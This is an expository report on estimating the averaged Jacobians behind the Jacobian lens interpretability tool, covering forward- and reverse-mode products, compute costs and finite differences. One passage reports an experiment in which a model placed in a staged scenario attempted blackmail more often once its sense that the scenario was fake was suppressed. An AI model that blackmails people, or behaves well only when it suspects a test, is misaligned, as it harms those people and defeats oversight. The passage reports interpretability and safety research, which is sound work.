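# Estimating large neural-network Jacobians with random probes, low-rank sketches and forward-mode differentiation

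## What a network's Jacobian is and why interpretability wants it

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives. It has a row for each output and a column for each input, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. Every neural network made of differentiable parts has a Jacobian, and so does any stretch of a network between two of its layers. In July 2026, a team at the AI company Anthropic gave researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, a particular use for these matrices. The team published the Jacobian lens, a tool that decodes a language model's intermediate states into words using one large Jacobian per layer. Computing those matrices exactly is slow, and the faster ways of estimating them differ considerably in how much computation they need and how much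 accuracy they lose.

### A two-by-two example

Take a function with two inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_1^3, \qquad y_2 = 4x_1x_2 + x_2.$$

Differentiating each output by each input gives

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3x_1^2 & 0 \\ 4x_2 & 4x_1 + 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(1,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the point (1, 1) the outputs are 1 and 5. If $x_1$ rises by 0.01, the first column of the Jacobian gives predicted increases of 0.03 and 0.04 in the outputs, and the actual increases are 0.0303 and 0.04. If $x_1$ rises by 1, the predicted increases are 3 and 4, and the actual increases are 7 and 4. The Jacobian is a first-order description, accurate near the point where it is evaluated. Its entries also change from point to point. At (−1, 1), for example, the bottom right entry is −3 instead of 5.

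This report often measures a matrix's size by its Frobenius norm or its singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for the matrix at (1, 1) is √50, or about 7.07. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches a particular set of perpendicular input directions, starting with the direction it stretches most. For the same matrix, raising both inputs equally gives the largest stretch, 6.71, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount gives the smallest, 2.24. The squares of the singular values add up to the square of the Frobenius norm (45 + 5 = 50). When a large matrix has a few big singular values and many tiny ones, a handful of directions describes it almost completely, and several of the methods that need little computation depend on that.

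### The averaged Jacobian and the Jacobian lens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep one vector at each token position, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and updates. The number of coordinates in that vector is the hidden size, $d$. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

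Suppose someone nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position $t$. Because later positions draw on earlier ones, it shifts the final vector at every later position $t'$ as well. Each pair of positions therefore has its own $d \times d$ Jacobian. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average them all:

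$$J_\ell = \big\langle J_{t \to t'} \big\rangle_{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'}, \qquad J_{t \to t'} = \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $L$ is the last layer, the angle brackets denote an average, and $J_\ell$ is the averaged Jacobian. By default, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand 128-token sequences sampled from text like that used in pretraining. Each sequence contains 8,256 pairs with $t' \ge t$, so each matrix averages over about eight million pairs. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the result as an averaged first-order causal operator and notes that the sensitivities being averaged are far from uniform across positions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they studied most, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the next-to-last layer because including the last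 one sometimes added noise.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, puts this matrix in the place of all the layers after $\ell$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

One multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, then applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to get a score for each token. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list called the readout. Its top tokens are those that the activation tends, on average, to make the model output, now or later in the text.

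Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one token. If $u$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix $W_U$, its J-lens vector is $v = J_\ell^\top u$. To first order, a small change $\delta$ to the activation changes the token's score in a given context by $u^\top J_c\,\delta$, where $J_c$ is that context's Jacobian. Averaged over contexts, the change in score is $u^\top J_\ell\,\delta = v \cdot \delta$. For a given length of $\delta$, this is largest when $\delta$ points along $v$, so the J-lens vector is the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives this argument, with the linear part of the final normalization folded into $u$.

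### Why average over prompts

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things, as Gurnee and colleagues explain: the model's general disposition to say a word, and the particular use that this prompt makes of the concept. Averaging is meant to keep the general part. The small example shows how. The Jacobians at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) average to

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

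Averaging the two Jacobians leaves the first input's column unchanged, because that input has the same effect at both points. The second input has a strong effect at each point but with opposite signs, so most of it cancels.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turn this into an identity. For any input direction $v$ of unit length,

$$\|J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

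Here $a$ is the average size of the response to a nudge along $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1: $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the response is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how well it agrees across contexts. For the second input in the example, the average size is 4 and the length of the averaged response is 1, so $\rho_c$ is one quarter. A direction can produce a large response on every prompt but a very small one under the averaged matrix. In open-weight models, the directions the J-lens picked out scored higher on these measures than random directions, as the theory predicts.

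Ostrow and colleagues stress that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the matrices that went into it. In the two-by-two example, the smaller singular value is 2.24 for one original matrix and 1.61 for the other, but 0.59 for their average. Multiplication by a fixed vector commutes with averaging, so one can compute the product for each prompt and average the results. Norms and singular values do not commute with averaging, so averaging them over prompts gives the wrong answer for the averaged matrix.

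Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the plain average, so it may not be the best one to use. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines these Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it surfaced intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably. The result is still one linear map per layer, so the discussion of problem size below also applies to J++, though it requires fitting more Jacobians.

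### How it differs from earlier lenses

mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, defines a lens loosely as anything that takes a model's activations and produces output that people can more or less interpret, usually a distribution over tokens. The oldest of the family is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, according to the tutorial *The logit lens*. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer. In the formula above this amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, that is, to assuming that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. The assumption is fair in late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and gets worse further back.

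The tuned lens drops that assumption. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, train an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) for each layer so that its decoded output matches the model's final prediction. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave interpretable results in earlier layers.

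The tuned lens and the J-lens both correct for the change of coordinates between layers, but the tuned lens uses a trained matrix and the J-lens uses one computed from derivatives. A trained map uses any correlation that helps predict the output, including one between a concept in layer 40 and an answer that the model works out only in layer 60. A derivative measures how the output changes when the activation changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens therefore tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer early. On one prompt that required two inference steps, the J-lens readout passed through "color" and "Mars" before it reached the answer, "red", whereas the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward (they number layers from 0 to 100 by depth).

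### What Gurnee and colleagues found

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, the J-lens ranks "spider" highly, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" coordinates, the answer became 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, swaps put the expected new answer first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes one swap of "France" for "China" that changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. In the full set of trials, 76 of 192 succeeded. Sparse combinations of J-lens vectors never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Yet removing the strongest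 vectors brought multi-step reasoning performance close to zero in the heaviest version of the experiment, and left sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions almost unaffected. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model has something like the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small shared store that many processes draw on.

They acknowledge that the lens can identify only concepts with single-token names, that its readouts in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and that some later readouts are also hard to interpret. Researchers have used it despite these limits. In November 2026, for instance, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* to interpret what single neurons add to the residual stream, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used it to describe what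 a given direction disposes a model to say.

### Thirty-eight million entries, and four things to want from them

With a hidden size of 6,144, the averaged Jacobian of one layer has 6,144², or about 38 million, entries. At two bytes each, they fill 75 megabytes, which is easy to store. Obtaining them is harder because they can't be computed from the model's weights alone. Attention, normalization and the activation functions all depend on the vectors passing through them, so the same weights give a different Jacobian on every prompt. One has to run the model on text and differentiate it.

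Many questions need far fewer than 38 million numbers. For example, the release *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* contains full 4,096 by 4,096 Jacobians at 16 layers, but only for the finished model. For each training checkpoint, it has the products of one layer's transposed Jacobian with 32 random vectors, which are 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The vectors are the same at every checkpoint, so any drift in the products comes from the model.

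Producing ranked readouts over the whole vocabulary, for activations not known in advance, requires the full averaged Jacobian. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass (differentiating from the output back to the chosen layer) per hidden dimension for each prompt. Two alternatives need less computation. Random probing gives a noisy estimate of the same matrix, while regression on stored activations needs no derivatives but estimates something slightly different.

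The leading singular directions are enough to show which directions the later layers amplify most, and a sketch can find them using somewhat more random vectors than the number of directions wanted. How well they approximate the full lens depends on the token and the layer. Ostrow and colleagues write each J-lens vector as a weighted sum of the singular directions, where each weight is the singular value times the overlap between that direction's output and the token's unembedding vector. Truncating the sum therefore hurts some tokens much more than others. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens vectors of Sonnet 4.5 collapse into a small subspace in the early layers and spread over most of the residual stream about a third of the way up. Low-rank methods therefore look most promising in the layers where the lens is least informative.

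Some uses of the Jacobian require only a single number. One variant of the lens leaves out any prompt whose Jacobian has an unusually large Frobenius norm, which a few random probes per prompt can estimate without forming the matrix.

The last case, the response for a few chosen tokens, takes little compute to calculate exactly. Since $v = J_\ell^\top u$, one backward pass per prompt yields a token's J-lens vector, whatever the hidden size. In one safety experiment, Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail someone, and removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. At a hidden size of 6,144, those 28 vectors would take 28 backward passes per prompt, compared with 6,144 for the full matrix. However, they had chosen the 28 tokens from those that ranked high in full J-lens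 readouts of the same prompts, which required the whole matrix.

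## What one forward-mode or reverse-mode product costs

Each of the 28 backward passes in the blackmail example computes a vector-Jacobian product (VJP), which multiplies the Jacobian $J$ from the left by a vector $u$ and returns $u^\top J$, a weighted combination of $J$'s rows. A Jacobian-vector product (JVP) multiplies $J$ from the right by a vector $v$ and returns $Jv$, a weighted combination of its columns. Software can compute either product, exact up to rounding, without constructing $J$. Most methods for estimating a Jacobian consist of choosing which products to compute, so one product on one prompt is a convenient unit of compute.

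### Both products worked by hand

Take a network with two layers. The first multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and squares each coordinate of the result, and the second multiplies by $W_2$:

$$a = W_1x, \quad h = a^2, \quad y = W_2h, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $x = (1, 1)$ the chain rule gives the Jacobian as a product of one matrix per step. The middle matrix holds the derivatives of the squares, $2a = (4, 2)$:

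$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 \\ 16 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Forward-mode differentiation computes a JVP. It starts with $v$ at the input and carries along a second vector, the tangent, which is the rate at which the current state changes as the input moves in the direction $v$. Reverse-mode differentiation computes a VJP. It first runs the network normally, then starts with $u$ at the output and walks back, carrying a cotangent, which is the rate at which $u \cdot y$ changes with each coordinate of the current state. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, the numbers are:

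| Stage | Value | Tangent (read down) | Cotangent (read up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (8, 2) |
| $a$ | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| $h$ | (4, 1) | (4, 4) | (1, 1) |
| $y$ | (5, 7) | (8, 16) | (1, 0) |

The final tangent is the first column of $J$, and the final cotangent is the first row. The dot product of tangent and cotangent is 8, the top left entry of $J$, in every line of the table, so you can check an implementation by computing it at each step.

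Both modes use the same three matrices, but forward mode multiplies from the right and reverse mode from the left. Each step therefore multiplies a matrix by a vector, not by another matrix. *The Mode of Null-A* (2026) describes this use of associativity as the way automatic differentiation avoids computing or storing $J$.

The two modes differ in memory use at the squaring step, whose derivative depends on $a = (2, 1)$. Forward mode uses $a$ during the forward pass and can then discard it. Reverse mode must store $a$ because it doesn't reach the squaring step until the backward pass.

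### Arithmetic and memory

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer's forward pass is multiplying activations by weight matrices. For each of these multiplications, forward mode adds one by the same matrix, and reverse mode adds one by its transpose. A product in either mode therefore adds about as much arithmetic as one forward pass. The backward pass in training takes about twice that, because it also computes weight gradients, which require another multiplication of the same size for each weight matrix. Fitting a Jacobian doesn't require these gradients.

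Attention is an exception because it multiplies activations by other activations. The product rule turns each of these multiplications into two, in both modes. This adds little arithmetic on short prompts. In a standard layer with hidden size $d$ and $12d^2$ weights, these multiplications take about $T/(6d)$ times as much arithmetic as the weight matrices for a prompt of $T$ tokens. At 128 tokens, this ratio is 2% for a hidden size of 1,024 and 0.35% for 6,144.

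Measurements on gpt2-medium, a model with 355 million parameters and a hidden size of 1,024, fit this estimate. A backward pass without weight gradients used 0.95 times as many operations as the forward pass but took 1.30 times as long on an L4 GPU, because the backward routines use the hardware less efficiently. With eight rows computed together, the backward pass took about 5 milliseconds plus 9 milliseconds for each layer it crossed.

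*Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025), which estimates gradients from JVPs along random directions, puts the time and memory for a forward-mode product at about twice those of a plain function evaluation. This includes the evaluation itself, so the tangent adds about one forward pass. If $k$ products on the same prompt share one ordinary forward pass, the total is about $k + 1$ forward passes in either mode.

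Reverse mode needs more memory than forward mode, though less than it needs in training. In the example, the backward step through $W_2$ used $W_2$ but not the value of $h$. Only the nonlinear steps need stored values: normalization, attention and the activation function. In a standard layer, they need roughly ten vectors of length $d$ per token. A model with 66 such layers and a hidden size of 6,144 would store about 1 gigabyte for a 128-token prompt at two bytes per number. Forward mode needs only the current layer's values and tangents, or about 30 megabytes.

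A gigabyte is little next to the weights of a model that size, so memory is seldom the deciding factor when prompts are short, though it can be on a small machine. *JLence*, an independent reproduction of the Jacobian lens on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, ran the open model Gemma-2-9b in 32-bit precision, where the weights alone took about 34 gigabytes. Storing the activations of a 512-token corpus through all the backward passes needed too much memory, so the instructions recommend about 128 tokens instead.

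The standard remedy is checkpointing, which stores the state at only some layers and recomputes the layers between them during the backward pass. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff, in which memory falls to about the square root of the number of steps but one extra forward pass is needed. The extra pass adds about a third to the arithmetic in training. It could double the arithmetic for a Jacobian, since each VJP would need its own recomputation as well as a backward pass that takes no more arithmetic than a forward pass. Processing many VJPs together avoids most of this extra work because they can share the recomputed values.

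### A tie for one layer, and what breaks it

The textbook rule is to choose a mode by counting inputs and outputs. Each JVP gives one column of the Jacobian, which has one column per input, so forward mode suits functions with few inputs and many outputs. The documentation of *rlx-autodiff 0.2.2*, a small differentiation library, recommends forward mode for such functions. Reverse mode suits functions with many inputs and few outputs. Training is the extreme example, since a single VJP gives the gradient of one loss with respect to billions of weights. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026), whose training method needs the Jacobian of $N$ errors with respect to $M$ weights, calculates that this takes $N$ single-sample VJPs or $MN$ single-sample JVPs, since every column involves every sample.

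The Jacobian between two layers of a transformer is square, so forward mode and reverse mode both need $d$ products to compute it, and each product takes about the same arithmetic. For one source layer and one target layer, the rule therefore gives no reason to prefer either mode.

The intermediate lines of the table show that the cotangent passed through $(1, 1)$ at $h$ on its way back to $x$. This is the first row of the Jacobian from $h$ to $y$. A VJP that starts at the final layer thus yields, for each earlier layer it passes, one row of the Jacobian from that layer to the final layer. On its way to $y$, the tangent passed through $(4, 4)$ at $h$, the first column of the Jacobian from $x$ to $h$. A JVP that starts at a source layer yields one column of the Jacobian from that layer to each later layer.

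The Jacobian lens needs Jacobians from many source layers to one target layer. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* covers all 65 layers before the last in Inkling, a model with about 950 billion parameters, 66 layers and a hidden size of 6,144. Reverse mode obtains all 65 matrices from 6,144 VJPs per prompt. Forward mode would need 6,144 JVPs for each source layer, or 399,360 in all. That is 65 times as many products but about 33 times as much arithmetic, because JVPs from later layers cross less of the network, 33 layers on average instead of 65.

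Someone who wants to compare target layers for a single source layer faces the opposite situation. One such question is whether to stop at the last layer or the next-to-last, a choice that Gurnee and colleagues had to make. There, $d$ JVPs cover every target, while reverse mode needs a new set of VJPs for each. The products needed per prompt are:

| What one wants | Forward mode | Reverse mode |
|---|---|---|
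| One source layer, one target layer | $d$ | $d$ |
| $S$ source layers, one target layer | $Sd$ | $d$ |
| One source layer, $R$ target layers | $d$ | $Rd$ |
| One token's J-lens vector at one layer | $d$ | 1 |
| The readout for one known activation | 1 | $d$ |

The last line follows because the lens formula uses the Jacobian only in the product $J_\ell h_\ell$. If the activation is known before the fit, one JVP per prompt is enough, and the average of those products is the vector to decode.

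### Summing over token positions

The two-layer example had only one position, but the averaged Jacobian covers every pair of positions $t \le t'$. Because of linearity, we don't need to take the pairs one by one, which would multiply the number of products.

In forward mode, one copies the same tangent $v$ to every position at the source layer. The tangent that arrives at position $t'$ of the final layer is then the sum of the effects from all the positions up to it. Adding these up over the final positions gives

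$$\sum_{t'} \sum_{t \le t'} J_{t \to t'}\,v = \Big(\sum_{t \le t'} J_{t \to t'}\Big)\,v.$$

Reverse mode starts with the same cotangent $u$ at every final position, backpropagates it, and sums the results over the source positions. This gives $u^\top$ times the same sum of matrices.

Suppose there are two positions with one coordinate each. The first position affects itself with strength 2 and the second with strength 3, and the second affects itself with strength 5. Forward mode with a tangent of 1 at both positions gives 2 at the first output and 3 + 5 = 8 at the second, for a total of 10. Reverse mode with a cotangent of 1 at both outputs gives 2 + 3 = 5 at the first input and 5 at the second, which also total 10. Dividing by the number of pairs, here three, gives the average. For a 128-token prompt, a single product covers all 8,256 pairs. Some source positions can be excluded by setting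 their tangents to zero in forward mode or leaving them out of the final sum in reverse mode.

*JLence* implements the reverse version by adding one vector of zeros at each layer, shared by all positions. Differentiating the summed output with respect to that vector sums over the source positions, and one backward pass does this for all layers. In a check of this kind of saving, the release *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports that its batched computation over all layers matched a layer-by-layer one exactly, and that its VJPs agreed with a brute-force Jacobian to within 5.4 × 10⁻⁷.

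### Why not multiply the layers' Jacobians?

The chain rule writes the Jacobian as a product of one matrix per layer. Computing these matrices and multiplying them would be feasible for a network that processes a single vector, but in a transformer they are too large for this to be practical. Attention lets each position affect all later ones, so a layer's Jacobian has to relate the vectors at all positions. With 128 tokens and a hidden size of 6,144, the full state has 786,432 coordinates, and the matrix has the square of that, about 6 × 10¹¹ entries. At two bytes per entry, the matrix for one layer and one prompt would take 1.2 terabytes.

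Almost half of those entries are zero, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. Even skipping the zeros, multiplying two such matrices takes about 230 times as much arithmetic as carrying 6,144 vectors through a standard layer. Differentiation software needs far less arithmetic because it uses the layer's structure, in which the same weight matrix acts separately at every position and only attention connects positions.

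Averaging each layer's Jacobian over positions and prompts before multiplying would leave 66 matrices of manageable size, but their product differs from the matrix the lens uses. Suppose two layers with one coordinate each have derivatives 1 and 3 on one prompt, and 3 and 1 on another. The combined derivative is 3 on both prompts, so its average is 3. Each layer's average derivative is 2, so the product of the averages is 4.

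A Jacobian can also be computed starting from a middle layer. Suppose a function has 1,000 inputs, a middle layer with 10 coordinates, and 1,000 outputs. Ten VJPs from the middle layer back to the input and ten JVPs from the middle layer to the output give two thin matrices whose product is the full Jacobian. This is faster than using only forward mode or only reverse mode, which would take 1,000 products. The shortcut does not help between transformer layers, because the residual stream has the same width throughout.

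*Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) cites Naumann's 2008 result that finding the order that needs the least arithmetic is, in general, NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For a simple chain of matrices of known sizes, a standard algorithm finds the best bracketing quickly. The difficulty arises in computations whose steps branch and rejoin.

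### Processing many products at once

A GPU multiplies a weight matrix by 64 vectors in much less than 64 times the time it needs for one, because it loads the matrix only once. Practical fits therefore compute many products together, which reduces the time per row but not the arithmetic. The Inkling fit processes 64 output coordinates per backward pass, so its 6,144 rows take 96 passes.

The simpler of the two ways to do this is to run the model on several copies of the prompt and give each copy a different cotangent. This also multiplies the memory for stored activations by the number of copies, so with the 1-gigabyte estimate above, 64 copies would need about 64 gigabytes. The gpt2-medium measurements used this method. Eight copies worked best, but the GPU still reached only 12% of its peak arithmetic rate.

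The other way keeps one copy of the activations and sends many cotangents back through it. Each extra product then adds only its cotangents, which reverse mode needs to hold for just one layer at a time. PyTorch's vmap function does this by turning code written for one vector into code for many. curvlinops, a PyTorch library for large matrices that arise in deep learning, applies vmap to both JVPs and VJPs, though for Jacobians with respect to a model's weights. *JLence* avoids vmap on Apple hardware because vmap might return zeros without warning, and computes the products one at a time instead.

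### Forward mode on language models

Forward-mode fits of the lens seem to be rare. Ostrow and colleagues made one for small transformers that they had trained on an artificial prediction task, averaging over about 19,000 source tokens. Their choice of forward mode makes sense by the textbook rule because they differentiated the token scores instead of the final residual vector. This made the Jacobian non-square, with 128 inputs and, in two of the three main experiments, 513 outputs. Forward mode had to start again for each of the two source layers, but 256 JVPs per source token would still cover both, whereas reverse mode would need 513 VJPs.

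Ostrow and colleagues used reverse mode to compute 768 exact Jacobians for each of four open language models, with hidden sizes from 2,304 to 5,120. Each Jacobian was of the last layer with respect to the middle layer, so neither mode had an advantage in arithmetic. They used JVPs to follow a given direction over the next 128 token positions. A JVP with a tangent at one position gives the response at every later position in one pass, whereas a VJP gives only one combination of the Jacobian's rows, which is not enough to recover the full response to that direction.

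*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses both kinds of product. A JVP gives the change in all the model's token scores when an activation moves in a chosen direction. The method converts this into a change in probabilities, then uses a VJP to map it back to activation space. It never forms the Jacobian, which would have a row for every token in the vocabulary.

Reverse mode alone can also compute a JVP. The VJP $J^\top u$ is linear in $u$, so differentiating $v \cdot J^\top u$ with respect to $u$ gives $Jv$. In the two-layer example, with $u = (p, q)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, $v \cdot J^\top u$ is $8p + 16q$, and its gradient is the first column of $J$, $(8, 16)$. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) applies this double-backward method to the Jacobian lens on a language model. The method takes a fixed number of passes per product, whatever the hidden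 size, but loses forward mode's memory advantage. It also can't use fused attention kernels, the fast GPU routines that compute attention in one step, because they don't support second derivatives. The computation therefore used plain attention in 32-bit precision.

Speed alone is not a strong reason to prefer true forward mode over the double-backward method. Balestriero and Baraniuk timed both on 13 image-processing networks, and the double-backward method was usually as fast or slightly faster. For the image classifier ResNet-50 on one GPU, it took 15 milliseconds and forward mode took 19. These timings are from 2021, and none of the networks was a transformer.

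### Finite differences

Without differentiation software, one can approximate a JVP by running the model twice, with the activation shifted a small step $\varepsilon$ in each direction:

$$Jv \approx \frac{F(h + \varepsilon v) - F(h - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

A central difference takes two forward passes and stores no activations for a backward pass, so it runs on software that supports only inference. The step size is hard to choose, and if it is too large, the function's curvature distorts the result. For $x^3$ at $x = 1$, where the derivative is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.01 and a step of 0.01 gives 3.0001. Making the step ten times smaller reduces this error a hundredfold.

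Rounding error, by contrast, grows as the step shrinks. Near 10,000, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.001 apart. If an output of that size has a derivative of 1, a step of 0.1 changes it by 0.2 between the two runs, and rounding the two outputs can shift the derivative estimate by about 0.5%. With a step of 0.001, the output changes by only 0.002, and the error can reach almost 50%. Large models tend to have large activations, which makes rounding error worse.

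*JLence* found the same pattern on Gemma-2-9b. The finite-difference product differed from the analytic Jacobian's by 0.5% at a step of 0.1, 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001. A step of 0.01 worked well for smaller models, and with suitable steps the error stayed between 0.5% and 2.1% across four models. *JLence* used the approximation to get full-vocabulary readouts for single activations without fitting the whole matrix. On a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranked first in Gemma-2-9b's readout by layer 25 of 42, six layers earlier than with the logit lens.

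Higher precision nearly removes the rounding error. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a check in 64-bit precision, used because cancellation had obscured the signal in 32-bit. The largest relative error fell to 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. Large models usually run in 16-bit formats, where rounding error is much larger. In the common bfloat16 format, neighboring numbers near 10,000 are 64 apart, so a change of 0.2 would normally disappear. Finite differences are therefore most useful for checking an implementation on a small model, or for a few readouts on a model that fits in memory at 32 bits.

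Balestriero and Baraniuk avoid the small step for networks whose nonlinearities are piecewise linear, such as the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. They record which units are active on the original input, then run the network on a second input with that pattern held fixed. Subtracting the two outputs gives the exact JVP. On average, this was about twice as fast as the fastest alternative they tested. The method doesn't directly apply to language models, because the softmax in attention and most of their activation functions are curved.

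## Computing the whole averaged Jacobian exactly

The standard method for fitting the Jacobian lens computes every row of every prompt's Jacobian with reverse-mode products, then averages the results. Apart from rounding, its only error comes from using a limited sample of prompts.

### The published algorithm

Gurnee and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode. For each prompt, it works as follows:

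1. Run the model forward once and keep what the backward passes will need.
2. Choose an output coordinate $i$. At every position of the target layer, set the cotangent to 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere.
3. Run one backward pass. At each earlier layer, this yields one vector of length $d$ for every source position $t$: row $i$ of $J_{t \to t'}$, summed over all target positions $t' \ge t$.
4. Average these vectors over the source positions. The result is row $i$ of the prompt's Jacobian at that layer.
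5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all $d$ coordinates.

The last step averages the matrices over prompts. With the default corpus of 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, a model with a hidden size of 6,144 needs about 6.1 million products.

Step 3 sums over target positions, and step 4 averages over source positions. The documentation of *jacobian-lens*, the reference code that Anthropic released, confirms this order. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the result is $(T+1)/2$ times the average over pairs, or 64.5 times at 128 tokens. In the earlier example with two positions, the gradients at the two source positions were 5 and 5, so the algorithm returns 5, whereas the average over the three pairs is 10/3. This factor doesn't affect readouts, because the final normalization divides out any overall scale, but it does change the Frobenius norm, so norms from two implementations are comparable only if both use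 the same convention. If prompts vary in length, the longer ones also count for more.

Implementations differ in which positions they include. Many skip the first 16 as source positions, because the first tokens of a text tend to attract attention whatever they contain. Gurnee and colleagues found that leaving out the first several tokens gave no meaningful improvement. Other differences are harder to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* went through four wrong attempts, all of which gave plausible numbers, and the errors were found only by comparing with a published lens. One convention to check is whether "layer $\ell$" means the residual stream entering or leaving that layer. The reference code uses the stream leaving it.

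### Counting the arithmetic

Carrying a vector back through a weight matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, at every token position. A whole fit therefore takes about

$$C \approx 2\,N\,T\,d\,n$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of weights that the backward pass crosses, $T$ is the number of tokens per prompt and $n$ is the number of prompts. The forward passes, one per prompt, are negligible.

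For small models, the estimate depends noticeably on whether the embeddings are counted. They make up about 53 million of gpt2-medium's 355 million parameters, and the backward pass never reaches them because it starts and ends in the residual stream. For the default recipe, the formula gives 7.9 × 10¹⁶ operations with the other 302 million parameters and 9.3 × 10¹⁶ with all 355 million. The gpt2-medium measurements give 8.2 × 10¹⁶, within 4% of the lower estimate, and the multiplications inside attention are enough to explain the difference. On one L4 GPU, each prompt took 22.4 seconds, or 6.2 hours for 1,000 prompts. A run over 100 prompts took 40 minutes, at which rate 1,000 would take 6.7 hours.

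A standard transformer has about $12d^2$ weights per layer, so the compute per prompt grows with the cube of the hidden size $d$. Doubling the hidden size with the number of layers fixed multiplies the compute for an exact fit by eight.

Training a model takes far more arithmetic than computing its averaged Jacobian. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. At a hidden size of 6,144, the default recipe takes as much arithmetic as training the same model on 262 million tokens. A training run of 10 trillion tokens would take about 38,000 times as much.

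In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, so $N$ should include only the active parameters. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses 41 billion per token, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. A 128-token prompt then takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, nearly 800 times as many as on gpt2-medium. Counting all the parameters would make the estimate 24 times too high. The inactive experts still take up memory, so even a fit on a single prompt needs several large GPUs.

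### The earliest layer sets the price

One backward pass computes a Jacobian row for every layer it crosses, so the compute time for a fit depends on the earliest layer needed, and later layers add only storage. At the speeds measured on gpt2-medium, going back to layer 20 of 24 takes about 5 seconds per prompt, to layer 12 about 14 seconds, and to layer 4 about 24 seconds.

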